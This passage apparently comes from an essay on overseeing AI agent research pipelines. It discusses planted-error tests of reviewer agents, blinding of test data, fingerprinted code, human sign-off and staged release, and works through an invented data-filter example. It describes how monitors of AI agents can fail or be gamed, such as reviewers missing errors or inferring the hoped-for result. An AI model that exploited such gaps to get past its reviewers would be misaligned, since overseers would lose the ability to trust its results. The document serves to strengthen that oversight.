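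Fixed numerical rules don't rely on the models' judgement, but they can be too lenient. Chen and colleagues automatically rejected any method that reduced a model's general abilities so much that the 95 per cent confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. The instruction-following test had only 200 questions, so a model could lose roughly 11 points and still pass. All ten winning methods passed, even though they all lowered scores on that test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a 5-point drop would take about five or six times as many.

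### Planted errors as a routine test

A team can measure how much its reviewer agents miss by giving them work with known errors. JFC tests its statistical fits in a similar way, with artificial signals. Nobody appears to have published a pipeline that regularly tests its reviewers on work with known errors, although the necessary tools exist.

The main obstacles to planting errors in a collaboration are much smaller in a team of agents. The tests do not waste colleagues' time or damage anyone's trust, and a reviewer that starts without memory does not become suspicious after the first one. The cost is also modest. InfoQ reports that Anthropic's code review costs $15 to $25 per change, so 60 tests at that rate would cost $900 to $1,500, though reviewing a whole analysis would cost more.

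The test should include clean copies, to measure false alarms. The team should also keep the answers out of any log or forum that agents can read. Some of the errors could come from restoring bugs that somebody found and fixed earlier in the project. These are more realistic than invented errors, but they leave out the kinds that nobody has noticed.

### Many readers and one signature

Collaboration-wide review works because the readers differ from one another, as they did for the three-boson paper. A thousand copies of one model would lack that variety. On one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, which was to make models stand by the truth when a user disagrees, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used the same basic approach. When Wen and colleagues' agents all started from the same prompt, they also soon settled on a few ideas.

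Different instructions help to some extent. Anthropic gave each of the nine agents in Wen and colleagues' study a slightly different, deliberately vague starting point, and the team improved faster and reached a higher score. But Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of their agents' ideas and their scores. Variety probably matters more in review than in the search for a good method, because a search needs only one success, while reviewers need to find all the serious errors. Instructions can change what a model checks, but they cannot give it the experience of someone trained in another field. Mixing models from several companies is worth trying, but for now a few human readers from outside the subject are the safer choice for important results.

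Software can easily handle the technical part of a signature, which is confirming who signed. Araque Espinosa and colleagues explain that ATLAS's FENCE system identifies its users through CERN's login service. A pipeline could similarly protect its human approval step by requiring a login that no agent has.

The other part is responsibility. A physicist who approves a bad paper may lose colleagues' respect, but an agent has no career or reputation to lose. A team could record what share of errors each reviewer agent catches and stop using those that catch too few. That gives the team a reason to choose reviewers carefully, but the agents still have no reason of their own to be careful. Moreno and colleagues likewise want humans to be publicly accountable for agents' mistakes.

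The signature means little if the person signing has no time to read the analysis. Ten pipelines that each finish an analysis in ten hours would produce 24 a day, and someone who needs half a day to check each one could check only two. Anthropic had this problem with software when its engineers' code output tripled in a year, review became a bottleneck, and many changes got only a quick skim. A team that wants the signature to mean something has to limit how many results it releases or find more people to sign.

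### An example: does a data filter help?

Suppose a team of agents wants to know whether a new filter for training data improves a small language model. The filter removes web pages that seem badly written. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The agents first write a plan, and a person approves it. Under the plan, the agents will train eight pairs of models. Both models in a pair start from the same random weights and train on the same amount of text, but one is trained on filtered pages and the other on unfiltered pages. The agents will then measure the filter's average gain in accuracy on a test of 4,000 questions. The filter succeeds if the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain lies entirely above zero. The agents must also leave out any test question that has a near-copy in the training data.

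The agents develop their code with 1,000 separate practice questions, then freeze everything:

fingerprint = hash(plan + code + settings + software versions + list of data files)

A separate process holds the 4,000 test questions under its own account. It accepts the 16 trained models only if they come with the approved fingerprint. It then uses the agents' frozen program to remove the copied questions, scores the models and stores the scores. The agents receive only a message confirming that the models loaded correctly.

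Reviewer agents from two companies check the plan, the code and the training logs. Their instructions label the two datasets A and B, and leave out who designed the filter and which result the team hopes for. A reviewer that reads the code can still tell which dataset is filtered and may guess the rest, so one reviewer sees only the logs, with file names and other clues removed. It is not yet known whether this makes AI reviewers more accurate, but the team could test it with its planted errors.

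Another process, which the reviewers cannot inspect, sends them 40 faulty copies of the project and 20 clean ones along with the real one. Each faulty copy contains one error:

| Planted error | Copies | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered models train for more steps | 10 | 10 |
| Practice questions leak into the training data | 10 | 9 |
| Code keeps only the best of several random starts | 10 | 7 |
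| Only the filtered models get carefully chosen settings | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 30 |

The catch rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 60 to 86 per cent. The reviewers also wrongly block two of the 20 clean copies. The faulty copies have different fingerprints, so the scoring process would reject any models trained with them, which prevents a planted error from reaching the published result.

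The work now stops until a person signs off. She sees the plan, the reviews and the table of planted errors. The reviewers caught only four of the ten copies with unequal settings, so she checks the settings of the real models herself. She finds no problem and approves the unblinding with her own login.

The scoring process releases all 16 scores once and then closes. The filtered models are better by 1.2 percentage points on average. The gain varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the interval is

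1.2 ± 2.36 × 0.9 ÷ √8 = 1.2 ± 0.75.

It runs from 0.45 to 1.95, and the filter has succeeded.

A colleague from another group then reads the draft and asks how the program recognised copied questions. It had removed only exact copies, although the plan was to remove near-copies too. There are 100 near-copies among the 4,000 questions. The filter tends to keep tidy pages such as old exam papers, so the filtered models had seen these questions more often. On average they answered 48 more questions correctly than the unfiltered models, and 25 of those were among the 100 near-copies. Without those 100 questions, the gain is 23 ÷ 3,900, or 0.59 percentage points.

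| Version | Questions | Gain (points) | 95% interval | Success under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As unblinded | 4,000 | 1.20 | 0.45 to 1.95 | Yes |
| Near-copies removed | 3,900 | 0.59 | −0.16 to 1.34 | No |

The program had departed from the approved plan by accident, so STAR's rules would allow the correction. The person who signed approves it under a new fingerprint, and the paper reports both numbers, explains the change, and concludes that the experiment did not establish a benefit. The agents may want to train more pairs, but because they have now seen the scores, that would be a new experiment requiring a new plan and new test questions.

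### Does every experiment need all the stages?

Staged review could slow down early research, when most ideas fail and an agent learns by trying things quickly. Wen and colleagues saw some evidence of this during development, though not in a controlled comparison. Their agents did worse when first given a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to a full training run, than with no prescribed sequence. Without one, the agents ran small experiments to test an uncertain assumption before committing to a full run. The fixed sequence did not include outside review, but a pipeline that required an approved plan for every quick test would probably have the same problem.

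Arguably, only results meant for release need to go through every stage. Physicists already work this way, since a CMS team may explore for years before pre-approval. Doing the same with agents would save reviewers a lot of time. If a person spent one hour reviewing each of Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods, the work would take most of a working year, while reviewing only the ten winning methods would take ten hours.

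Two safeguards have to be in place before the team decides to release a result. By then, its agents may have tried hundreds of variations, and the team can't hide data that they have already used. The team therefore has to lock away the final test data on the first day. It also has to log every attempt from the start, so that reviewers can see whether the result was the first of three attempts or the best of 300. Neither safeguard slows the agents much.

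A team that shares its findings also needs to define "release" carefully. Chen and colleagues' agents posted their results to a forum and built on one another's code. In a single comparison, removing the forum lowered the team's score from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent of the possible improvement. But a mistake posted there could spread to many later experiments, as a faulty calibration does in a collaboration. One or two reviewers should therefore check any finding before other agents depend on it, without going through the full procedure.
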